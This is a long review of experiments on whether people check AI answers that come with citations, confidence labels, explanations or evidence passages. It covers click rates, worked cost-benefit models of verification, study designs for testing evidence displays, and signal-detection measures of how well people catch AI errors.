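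These answers and the 9.8% in the experiment by Ding and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Someone who checks one answer in ten verifies "some of the time", and the survey's most common method was an online search, which the experiment couldn't record. People may also overstate how often they check. Asked whether they assumed that AI answers were accurate unless proven otherwise, survey respondents gave an average reply almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

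The June 2025 experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One of these advised watering the snake plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight. Some participants saw no indicator of reliability. Others saw source icons, one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence, or source icons together with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

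Before learning which answers were right, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average, and wrong ones 3.63. Indicators such as source icons and confidence labels had very small effects. People who saw source icons gave the highest accuracy ratings (3.79), but no two displays differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Source icons and a plain "high" or "low" confidence label both scored slightly higher on trust than a confidence percentage. In many comparisons, the displays did no better than no indicator.

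Once people knew whether the answer was right, the indicators made no measurable difference to trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. That is true of people who have just learned the correct answer, since they no longer need any other sign. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose at home usually never learns whether the answer was right, so the ratings people gave before they were told better reflect everyday use.

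Those ratings contradict the earlier findings less than they seem to. The published statistics imply that about 1,040 people saw either source icons alone or no indicator, roughly 520 in each group. Groups of that size are just large enough to reliably detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, roughly the effect that Ding and colleagues found. The study could easily have missed a real effect of that size, especially with so many displays to compare. The setting may also have weakened the effect. Participants had to study a single screenshot for at least 30 seconds and had nothing to click, so they may have relied more on the text than they would in a normal chat.

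This was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers deliberately showed people both right and wrong answers. They found no sign that confidence displays, with or without sources, helped people tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A high-confidence signal raised the accuracy ratings of both right and wrong answers, and a low-confidence signal lowered both.

### Is it reasonable to trust an answer more because it has a citation?

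Trusting a cited answer without opening the link can be sensible. People constantly rely on signs that they don't check, such as a doctor's certificate on the wall. A citation is a useful sign if right answers have one more often than wrong answers do. How much it should change a reader's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of being right, given a citation = odds of being right × P(citation | right) / P(citation | wrong)

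Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. If it cites a page for 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 720 right and 120 wrong answers have a citation. A cited answer is then right 86% of the time and an uncited one 50% of the time, so it makes sense for readers to trust cited answers more. But if the system cites a page for every answer, cited answers are right 80% of the time, and the presence of a citation doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

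The second case is closer to the site that Ding and colleagues built, which searched for a page to go with every answer. It is also close to many chatbots with web search, which give links with nearly all their factual answers. On such systems, the presence of a citation can't help readers spot wrong answers.

The presence of citations may still be a fair sign that one system is better than another. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, hiding the citations so that they couldn't influence the votes. People preferred the version with search when they asked for facts (p = 0.012), though not overall. If searching improves answers and citations usually mean that a system has searched, it is reasonable to trust a system with citations a little more than one without. The extra 0.4 points out of ten that participants gave to cited answers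 in 2024 might reflect an expectation that systems with citations give better answers.

People seem to respond to the presence of links more than to their content, but the evidence for this comes mostly from links they can't judge at a glance. One bad link among several made no difference, and irrelevant citations won nearly as many votes as supporting ones. Both findings show that the trust a citation brings doesn't depend on its quality, so a system with careless citations gains almost as much trust as one with careful citations. They don't show that people would ignore a bad source if they read it.

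People could in principle learn from experience which systems' citations to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people learn whether to trust an AI adviser. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

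The chatbots in these experiments didn't cite anything, so applying the result to citations is an inference. People who use cited answers rarely get such feedback, because they learn that an answer was wrong only if it causes a visible problem or contradicts something they come across later. Looking at a link doesn't have the same effect. In the study by Ding and colleagues, people who had looked at an irrelevant link trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before, perhaps because the link didn't show them that the answer was wrong.

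This puts the responsibility mainly on designers. A system can make its citations a better sign of a right answer by leaving them out when it finds no page that supports the statement, and by telling the reader that it found none. In the invented example, it would then cite 60% of the wrong answers instead of all of them. The gain depends on how well the system can recognise support, and a wrong answer would still get a citation if a page seemed to confirm it. Adding more links to each answer is a poor substitute, because five citations raised trust no more than one did and gave readers four more pages to check.

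## When people open the sources

A citation can raise readers' trust in an answer even if they never open the source, but they have to open it for the source to show them that the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at a web address for only 9.8% of cited answers. Records of ordinary browsing suggest even less interest in the sources.

### Clicks in everyday searching

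Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults, who let an app log every page they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary on the results page with links to sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

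The 1% figure is rough because the researchers never saw people's screens. They ran the same searches again in April, noted up to three sources in each summary, and counted a click if the person's next page was one of them. They therefore missed clicks on other sources and on sources that Google had replaced by April. They could also have overcounted, because when a page appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary.

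Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference between 8% and 15% remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They don't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but a randomised experiment gives better grounds for that claim. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen had 1,065 US Chrome users install an extension in early 2026 that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked nothing 72% of the time, compared with 54% for people whose summaries were hidden. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

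None of these figures measures whether people check the answers. Someone can click a source and leave before finding the relevant line. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in the revised version of the same experiment, roughly 18% of visits to outside sites ended within ten seconds. People can also check without clicking, by comparing the summary with the search results below it.

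Many searches need no click. In late 2026, Google began showing website owners how often people click through from its AI features. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* reports a consultant's review of ten sites, where people clicked 2.7% of the times an AI feature displayed the site, compared with 7.1% for web search overall. Another consultant, Lily Ray, reviewed more than 30 sites and found rates of 13% to 21% for many giveaways and about 0% for collections of quotations and greetings. People who clicked mostly had something left to do on the site, such as entering a competition or paying a bill. These rates count each appearance of a site, so they aren't comparable with Pew's 1% of visits. They also depend heavily on the choice of sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* gives an average of 0.15%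 for a different set, in which one site accounted for 93% of the appearances.

People report far more clicking than the logs record. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose income when people don't click. In the survey, 34% said they would click at least one media link after a Google search with an AI Overview, and 26% said the same of ChatGPT. Respondents were describing what they would do, so their answers are weak evidence of how often they actually click.

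The survey also suggests why the same person might click on one occasion and not on another. About a third felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely trusted it. Similarly, in interviews with 20 people who get news from AI for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), some said they scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without clicking, and reasoned that if they could trust CNN they could trust the answer. Scanning for names takes a second or two, but it can't show whether CNN reported what the answer attributes to it.

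### When a check is worth its cost

Not checking can be a sensible choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by it, often without being aware of doing so. If engaging costs more than it seems worth, they accept what the AI suggests. They describe this choice in words. For someone deciding whether to check an answer that they would otherwise accept, it comes to a simple condition. Checking pays if

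P(wrong) × P(error caught if checked) × loss > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss a check avoids. The loss is the harm a missed error would do to the person, measured here in minutes of their time.

Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong, that a person who checks a wrong answer notices the error 60% of the time, and that each check takes 90 seconds. On average, 100 checks take 150 minutes and catch six errors, so checking saves time if a missed error would waste more than 25 minutes. If only 2% of answers are wrong, 100 checks catch 1.2 errors, and a missed error would have to waste more than two hours. Shorter checks lower both thresholds.

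| Share of answers that are wrong | Checking pays above, if it takes 90 seconds | Checking pays above, if it takes 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| 2% | 2 hours 5 minutes | about 21 minutes |

People should therefore check less as models improve, which cancels some of the benefit of a better model. Suppose someone loses an hour to each error they miss. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, they do well to check every answer. In 1,000 answers, they catch 60 of the 100 errors and miss 40. With a newer system that is wrong 4% of the time, a check saves 1.44 minutes on average but takes 1.5, so they stop checking and all 40 errors get through. They miss as many errors as before, but save the 25 hours they used to spend on checks.

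That trade-off makes sense for the person if they bear the loss themselves. But a clerk checking a patient's dose puts in only as much effort as the clerk's own share of the harm from a mistake would justify. The same is true of a paid rater whose approval trains a model that others will use.

Even people who would suffer all the harm from a wrong answer can misjudge whether it is worth checking. They don't know how often the system is wrong on questions like theirs, and a fluent answer makes an error seem less likely. Checking takes effort right away, while the harm comes later and they may never trace it to the answer. They may also overrate a quick glance at the source, which takes some time but has almost no chance of catching an error.

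### Testing the account on mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

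In the first experiment, people who saw only the AI's suggestions accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small ones. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so people have little reason to rely on the AI. The coloured line made no reliable difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced how many wrong suggestions people accepted, because following a line is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

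The second experiment replaced the line with written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). The directions gave the same route, but people had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no route. In a small further test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

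The fourth experiment varied the reward. Each correct maze earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50. One suggestion in four was wrong, so even a perfect check raised expected earnings by at most 12.5 cents when the bonus was 50 cents. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that equals about 38 seconds of work. With a one-cent bonus, it equals less than one second. The earlier experiments had no bonus, but the size of the maze and the form of the route still affected how often people caught the AI's errors. Money therefore can't have been the only reason people checked. Perhaps they also wanted to do the task properly.

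The account also fits the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, where reading a justification took about as much effort as working through the question.

Evidence for a factual answer may not show an error as clearly as a maze does. A line through a maze wall proves that the route is wrong, so nearly everyone who looks will catch the error. The passage about Saint Anthony of Padua was true but didn't mention adoptive parents, so nothing in it proved the answer wrong. A faster way to read it would have sped up the check without making the error much easier to catch.

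### What happened when people opened the sources

The best evidence on real sources comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight factual yes-or-no questions in August 2024. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta. The answer could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity. The researchers found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

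| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). This is one of the few results in which an aid improved both figures.

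People caught the most errors when they saw sources alone, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The advantage of sources alone depends on how often the system is wrong. If 90% of answers were right and people behaved as they did here, they would decide correctly 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, who each saw four answers with links, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one for every answer. When sources came without an explanation, people opened them for 28.2% of the right answers and 27.9% of the wrong ones. By the cost-benefit condition, they should have checked more when an error was more likely. Either they couldn't tell when that was, or they were following a habit. The large groups who always or never opened links suggest that habit played a part.

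The next table combines answers with and without an explanation.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did better on both kinds of answer but took about twice as long (2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1). Kim and colleagues assigned the sources at random, but people chose whether to click them. Those who clicked may have been more careful or more interested, and might have done better anyway. They may also have clicked because they already doubted the answer. They rated the justification for wrong answers lower than people who didn't click (4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.87), but, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, they gave the ratings after clicking, so we can't tell whether the doubt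 came first.

Because sources were assigned at random, the experiment shows that adding them helped, but not how much of the help came from reading them. People rejected about 169 of 616 wrong answers with sources and about 120 of 616 without. If people who opened a link and people who didn't would both have rejected 19.5% without sources, about 27 of the 49 extra rejections came from those who opened one and 22 from those who didn't. The web addresses alone may have given some people a clue, but it's more likely that the two groups also differed in other ways.

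People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the pages were usually accurate. The worked example was therefore generous in assuming a 60% chance of catching an error. If the chance is 37%, one answer in ten is wrong and a check takes 90 seconds, checking saves time only if a missed error wastes more than about 40 minutes. Checking can also stop people from rejecting a right answer, as the table shows, but this calculation doesn't count that benefit.

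Before the experiment, researchers on the same project watched 16 people over video calls as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. They checked sources in 64% of the cases where they had any, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One of them had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened a source and found that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Being observed probably makes people more thorough, so supervised tests will overstate how often users of a finished product check sources.

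### Making the check cheaper

A designer can't do much about the loss, but can shorten the check, most directly by showing the passage on the screen instead of a link. Following a link means loading a page, finding the relevant lines and coming back. With the evidence on the screen, readers in the experiment by González and colleagues needed only 10 to 16 seconds per question. Showing the evidence saves less time when it is long. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, workers who saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs took two and a half minutes per claim.

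A display can also keep the passage folded until the reader opens it. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people about several designs for sources in a chatbot, most preferred a section that unfolds below the answer over a pop-up window, and they wanted each source linked to a specific statement. People do seem to open evidence that is one click away on the same screen. In the fact-checking experiment with Qwen2.5, participants without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time. But their only task was to judge claims, and nobody compared the folded documents with ordinary links, so the design may explain only part of the difference from the 26% in the study by Kim and colleagues.

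The position of the sources may matter too. Kim and colleagues found a slight tendency for people to open fewer sources when there was an explanation (p = 0.086). They suggest placing the sources above the explanation or making them more prominent, but didn't test either change.

Long answers need a link from each claim to its own evidence, so that a reader who doubts one statement doesn't have to search a whole paper. Showing the evidence this way can also reveal what an answer left out, which highlighting the supporting words can't do.

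### PaperTrail: less trust, the same reliance

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a display for researchers who question a language model about scientific papers. A model first splits every paper into claims and finds the sentences that support each one. When the user asks a question, one model writes the answer, and another splits it into claims and matches them with those in the papers. A panel beside the chat lists the relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it omits them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from the paper and the sentences that support it. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

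The researchers compared PaperTrail with a simpler version that worked more like current chatbots. The simpler version highlighted sentences in the answer, and clicking one showed the exact source text. This already made answers easier to check than a bare link would, so the study tested whether a finer breakdown helps more than the passage alone.

The participants were 26 NASA scientists and engineers who were unfamiliar with the four papers about Mars exploration used in the tasks. In one task, they edited a language model's draft of about 300 words comparing the four papers. In the other, they edited a model-written defence of one paper against likely criticism. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and used PaperTrail for one and the simpler version for the other.

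The study measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − *D* / *L*

Here *D* is the number of words that a person added, removed or replaced, and *L* is the length of the draft or the edited text, whichever is longer. The count ignores changes in word endings and common words such as "the". Reliance is 1 if the person changes nothing. If a draft has 150 counted words and the person replaces 40 of them, reliance is 1 − 40/150, or 0.73.

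| Average per participant | Simpler version | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on the evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but did not edit more of its text. With the simpler version, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06).

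More than half of the participants blamed the lack of time. One wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more and that they had "spent less time revising and checking". PaperTrail answered a list of prepared questions instantly, but it took about 90 seconds to answer a question that a participant typed in. Other participants found the screen cluttered, with panels in which they could read only a line or two at a time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface took attention away from the editing. They also suggest that some people may have trusted the text more once they could verify it while others trusted it less, so the two changes cancelled out.

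The cost-benefit condition offers another explanation. The participants were unpaid volunteers and nobody was going to publish the text, so missing an error had almost no consequences for them. People who trust the output less think errors are more likely, but their expected loss is still close to zero if each error does them almost no harm. One participant said the model's output was "close enough to complete the task at hand". If this explanation is right, the same display might change what researchers do with a manuscript under their own name, but we can't tell from this study.

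Another weakness is that the measure of reliance counts changed words, whether or not they were wrong. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the draft alone scores 1, the same as someone who never looked. One participant made no edits but asked several questions to verify the model's answers. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts or count how many errors people corrected, so the result doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help people catch mistakes.

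Some of the drop in trust may also come from irritation with a slow and crowded screen rather than from anything people learned about the answers. The trust questions covered only the language model, but people who found PaperTrail harder to use also trusted the model less (a correlation of 0.73).

### Requiring a check before acceptance

A system can make people check if they won't do so on their own. Designers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. One example is a delay before the AI's explanation appears, which gives people time to think for themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people estimated the nutritional content of meals from photographs. The forcing functions made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

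The experiment was about photographs, so it doesn't settle what would happen if a chatbot made people open a source before they could use an answer. The cost-benefit condition does show how much time such a rule could take. If 2% of answers are wrong and a check has a 60% chance of catching an error, a compulsory 90-second check on each of 1,000 answers takes 25 hours and catches 12 errors, or about two hours per error. People who think that is too much could open the page and close it again, which would satisfy the rule without catching any errors.

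Checking only the doubtful answers takes much less time. Suppose that the 100 answers with the lowest confidence contain ten of the 20 wrong ones. Checking those 100 takes two and a half hours and catches six errors, or 25 minutes per error caught. The team at Google DeepMind used the same idea when it sent people only the sentences its fact-checker was unsure about. The time saved depends on how well the confidence score identifies errors, and the ten wrong answers the system was confident about would reach the user unchecked.

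## Testing whether an evidence display catches errors

Someone who has built an evidence display can't read its effect off the published experiments. The result depends on which mistakes the AI makes, how often it makes them and who does the checking, so they have to run a test of their own. A study that could answer the question would go through these steps:

1. Collect answers, including the wrong ones, from the system that people will use. Mistakes that researchers write themselves may be easier or harder to catch.
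2. Settle which answers are right before the experiment, with experts who have more time and better sources than the participants will have. Otherwise nobody can tell a caught error from a wrongly rejected answer.
3. Assign people at random to the display or to a comparison group, and show every group the same answers, so that only the aid differs.
4. Pay people for accepting right answers and charge them for accepting wrong ones, so that they have a reason to check.
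5. Leave out the first few questions, while people are still getting used to the screen, and record how long each decision takes.
6. Report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.
7. Repeat the experiment with every group after people have had practice, since a display may help only beginners.

The experiment by González and colleagues did most of this, but each participant took part only once. Jain and colleagues tested practised raters and found that quotations no longer helped them.

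### Real mistakes and reliable labels

Sometimes a system makes too few mistakes to study. The small model that Irons and colleagues used got all 15 answers right, so they told it to write wrong answers too. They edited these to match the right answers in format and detail, so that style wouldn't reveal which answers were wrong.

Mistakes made this way may exaggerate how well a display of passages helps people catch errors. One wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, which an article about Scottish grouse is unlikely to mention, so the retrieved paragraphs would have contained nothing to support it. A system's own mistakes usually come from something in the text. The wrong answer about baseball's National League, for example, came with a sentence that contained both the number and the league's name.

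Labelling mistakes matter more as the system improves. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 answers, and the experts mislabel 2% of answers of either kind. They will mark 19 right answers as wrong, along with 49 of the 50 real errors. Of the 68 answers labelled wrong, 28% are actually right, and a participant who accepts one of those appears to have missed an error. To avoid this, researchers can have a second expert check every answer labelled wrong, as González and colleagues did when they removed answers that differed from the official one only in wording.

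Researchers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. Jain and colleagues let raters call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that it needed no source, and they counted the last four as rejections. Raters could also choose "can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as a mistake whether the sentence was right or wrong, so a rater who admitted doubt about a false sentence did as badly as one who approved it. A company that would send doubtful answers to a second person should count doubts and approvals separately.

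### Comparison groups

Each comparison group rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Group | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Question without an AI answer | What people would have believed anyway |
| AI answer alone | Whether the display changes how many wrong answers people accept |
| AI answer with calibrated confidence | Whether a single number would do as well |
| AI answer and a search engine | Whether the display beats what people can find themselves |
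| AI answer with the display | |
| The AI's answers without any people | Whether the people improve on the system |

The confidence group is a fair comparison only if the confidence is accurate, and models are often overconfident. González and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling. A model gives each candidate answer a raw score and converts the scores *z* into probabilities with a function σ. Temperature scaling first divides the scores by a constant *t*, giving σ(*z*/*t*), and researchers choose the *t* that makes the probabilities match how often the model is right. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 4 and 2, the model would be 88% confident in the higher-scoring one without scaling and 73% confident with *t* = 2. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

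The last row of the table, the AI's accuracy on its own, is easy to forget because measuring it needs no participants. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right on 78% of claims, and none of the five groups of people did better. This comparison isn't meaningful in a study where half the answers are wrong, because the researchers set the AI's score at 50% by choosing the questions.

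The answers from the first group, who never see the AI's answer, can also be used for one more comparison. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 decisions from ten earlier datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It was also more accurate than people who saw the AI's explanation as well in 11 of 16 comparisons.

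However, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice on the cases where the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A company that looked only at average accuracy would choose this procedure even if its main goal was to catch errors.

### How the AI's accuracy decides which display wins

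Displays of evidence raise the same problem, as the formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for highlights shows. It weights people's accuracy on right and wrong AI output by how often the AI is right (*M*). With the rates that Si and colleagues measured (87% and 35% for explanations, 79% and 54% for passages), it gives:

explanations = 0.87*M* + 0.35(1 − *M*)

passages = 0.79*M* + 0.54(1 − *M*)

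Passages and explanations are equal when 0.08*M* = 0.19(1 − *M*), which gives *M* = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. Passages are better if the AI is right less often than that, and explanations are better if it is right more often.

| AI right | Average accuracy, explanations | Average accuracy, passages | Errors let through per 1,000 answers, explanations | Errors let through per 1,000 answers, passages |
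|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 325 | 230 |
| 70% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 195 | 138 |
| 95% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 33 | 23 |
| 99% | 86.5% | 78.8% | 7 | 5 |

When an AI is right 95% of the time, people who read explanations judge 84% of its answers correctly, compared with 78% for people who read passages. Yet those who read explanations accept about 33 of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with 23 for those who read passages. Explanations score higher overall because people who read them reject only about 124 of the 950 right answers, while people who read passages reject about 200. Passages would therefore score higher in an experiment with half the answers wrong, and explanations in one with 5% wrong, even if people behaved the same way in both.

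The choice between passages and explanations depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. When the AI is 95% accurate, people shown explanations reject 76 fewer right answers per 1,000 than people shown passages, but accept 9.5 more wrong ones. Passages are better if accepting a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems likely for drug doses and unlikely for film trivia. At 99% accuracy, it would have to do more than about 42 times as much harm.

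The time spent checking also matters. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, checking 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours with explanations and 42 with passages. Catching the 9.5 extra errors with passages would therefore take about 25 more hours, or about two hours and 40 minutes per extra error.

Average accuracy also gives little support for explanations once the comparison includes the AI alone. Someone who accepted every answer would be right as often as the AI, which by the two formulas is more accurate than using either display when the AI is right more than about 73% of the time. Explanations are the most accurate of the three options only when the AI is right between about 70% and 73% of the time. Above that range, the reason to involve people is to catch errors, so the share of errors they catch is a better measure than their average accuracy.

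### Why the rates may change

All these figures are only valid if the four rates stay fixed as errors become rarer. That is doubtful, because people who seldom meet a mistake may stop looking for one. The closest evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when these were common, and 30% to 40% or more when they were rare. Laboratory studies usually put a target in half the images, whereas fewer than 1% of real bags and cancer scans contain one.

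A similar pattern appears when people judge one item at a time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

Studies of automated systems have had similar results. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

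The effect on answers with evidence could go in either direction, though, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that people become more reluctant to say they have found a rare target mainly when they learn after each decision whether they were right. Without feedback, the effect often disappears, and in some classification tasks it reverses, and people start to see targets in doubtful items. People who ask a chatbot a question seldom learn whether the answer was right.

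The workers in the experiment by González and colleagues apparently got feedback. They were told in the instructions that their bonus might show as negative during the task, and workers can see from a running total whether the last answer they accepted was right. Researchers studying a product whose users get no feedback should hide that total until the end.

The order of the answers can also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to make the system credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures to clinics, where errors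 are not staged.

A better AI would also make different mistakes. The 35% and 54% measure how people handled GPT-3.5's errors on claims written to fool people. If a newer model gets the easy claims right, its remaining errors may be harder to catch than those Si and colleagues studied.

A study can test the assumption by running some groups with few errors, but this takes many more people. Suppose the researchers want 400 decisions about wrong answers in each group, and each person judges 40 answers. If half the answers are wrong, 20 people are enough. If 5% are wrong, each person sees only two wrong answers, and the group needs 200 people. A reasonable compromise is to test all the displays with many errors and then retest only the best two at the expected error rate.

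Asking several people about each answer doesn't necessarily make up for missed errors. Epping and colleagues show that a majority vote does worse than a single person when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person has a probability *p* of catching an error and they judge independently, the probability that at least two of three catch it is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With passages, the chance *p* that one person catches an error is 0.54, and a majority vote of three people catches 56% of errors. With explanations, *p* is 0.35 and the vote catches 28%, which is fewer than one person would catch alone.

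Feedback may be a cheaper remedy. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a commercial labelling platform, which trains and scores workers by mixing in cases with known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unknown cases in every group. Workers missed fewer of these cells when half the known cases were cancerous than when 20% were. A company could likewise mix answers known to be wrong into its raters' work, although nobody has shown that this works for answers shown with evidence.

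### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

An evidence display can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept by helping them see which answers are wrong or by making them more suspicious of every answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates these two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer gives a person some impression of how right it seems, and that the person accepts every answer whose impression is above a personal threshold. Right answers seem more right on average, but some wrong answers seem better than some right ones. **Sensitivity**, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it in standard deviations, assuming that both sets of impressions follow bell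 curves with the same spread. A *d*′ of 0 means that the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. **Willingness to accept** depends on where the threshold lies, and researchers measure it with a number called *c*, which is negative when the person leans towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

Both numbers come from the same two rates, the share *H* of right answers that people accept and the share *F* of wrong answers that they accept:

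*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For explanations, *H* is 87%. People were correct on 35% of the claims where GPT-3.5 was wrong, so *F* is 65%. This gives *d*′ = 1.13 − 0.39 = 0.74. For passages, *H* is 79% and *F* is 46%, so *d*′ = 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91. The table also shows the other three groups from the same experiment.

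| What workers saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Sensitivity (*d*′) | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

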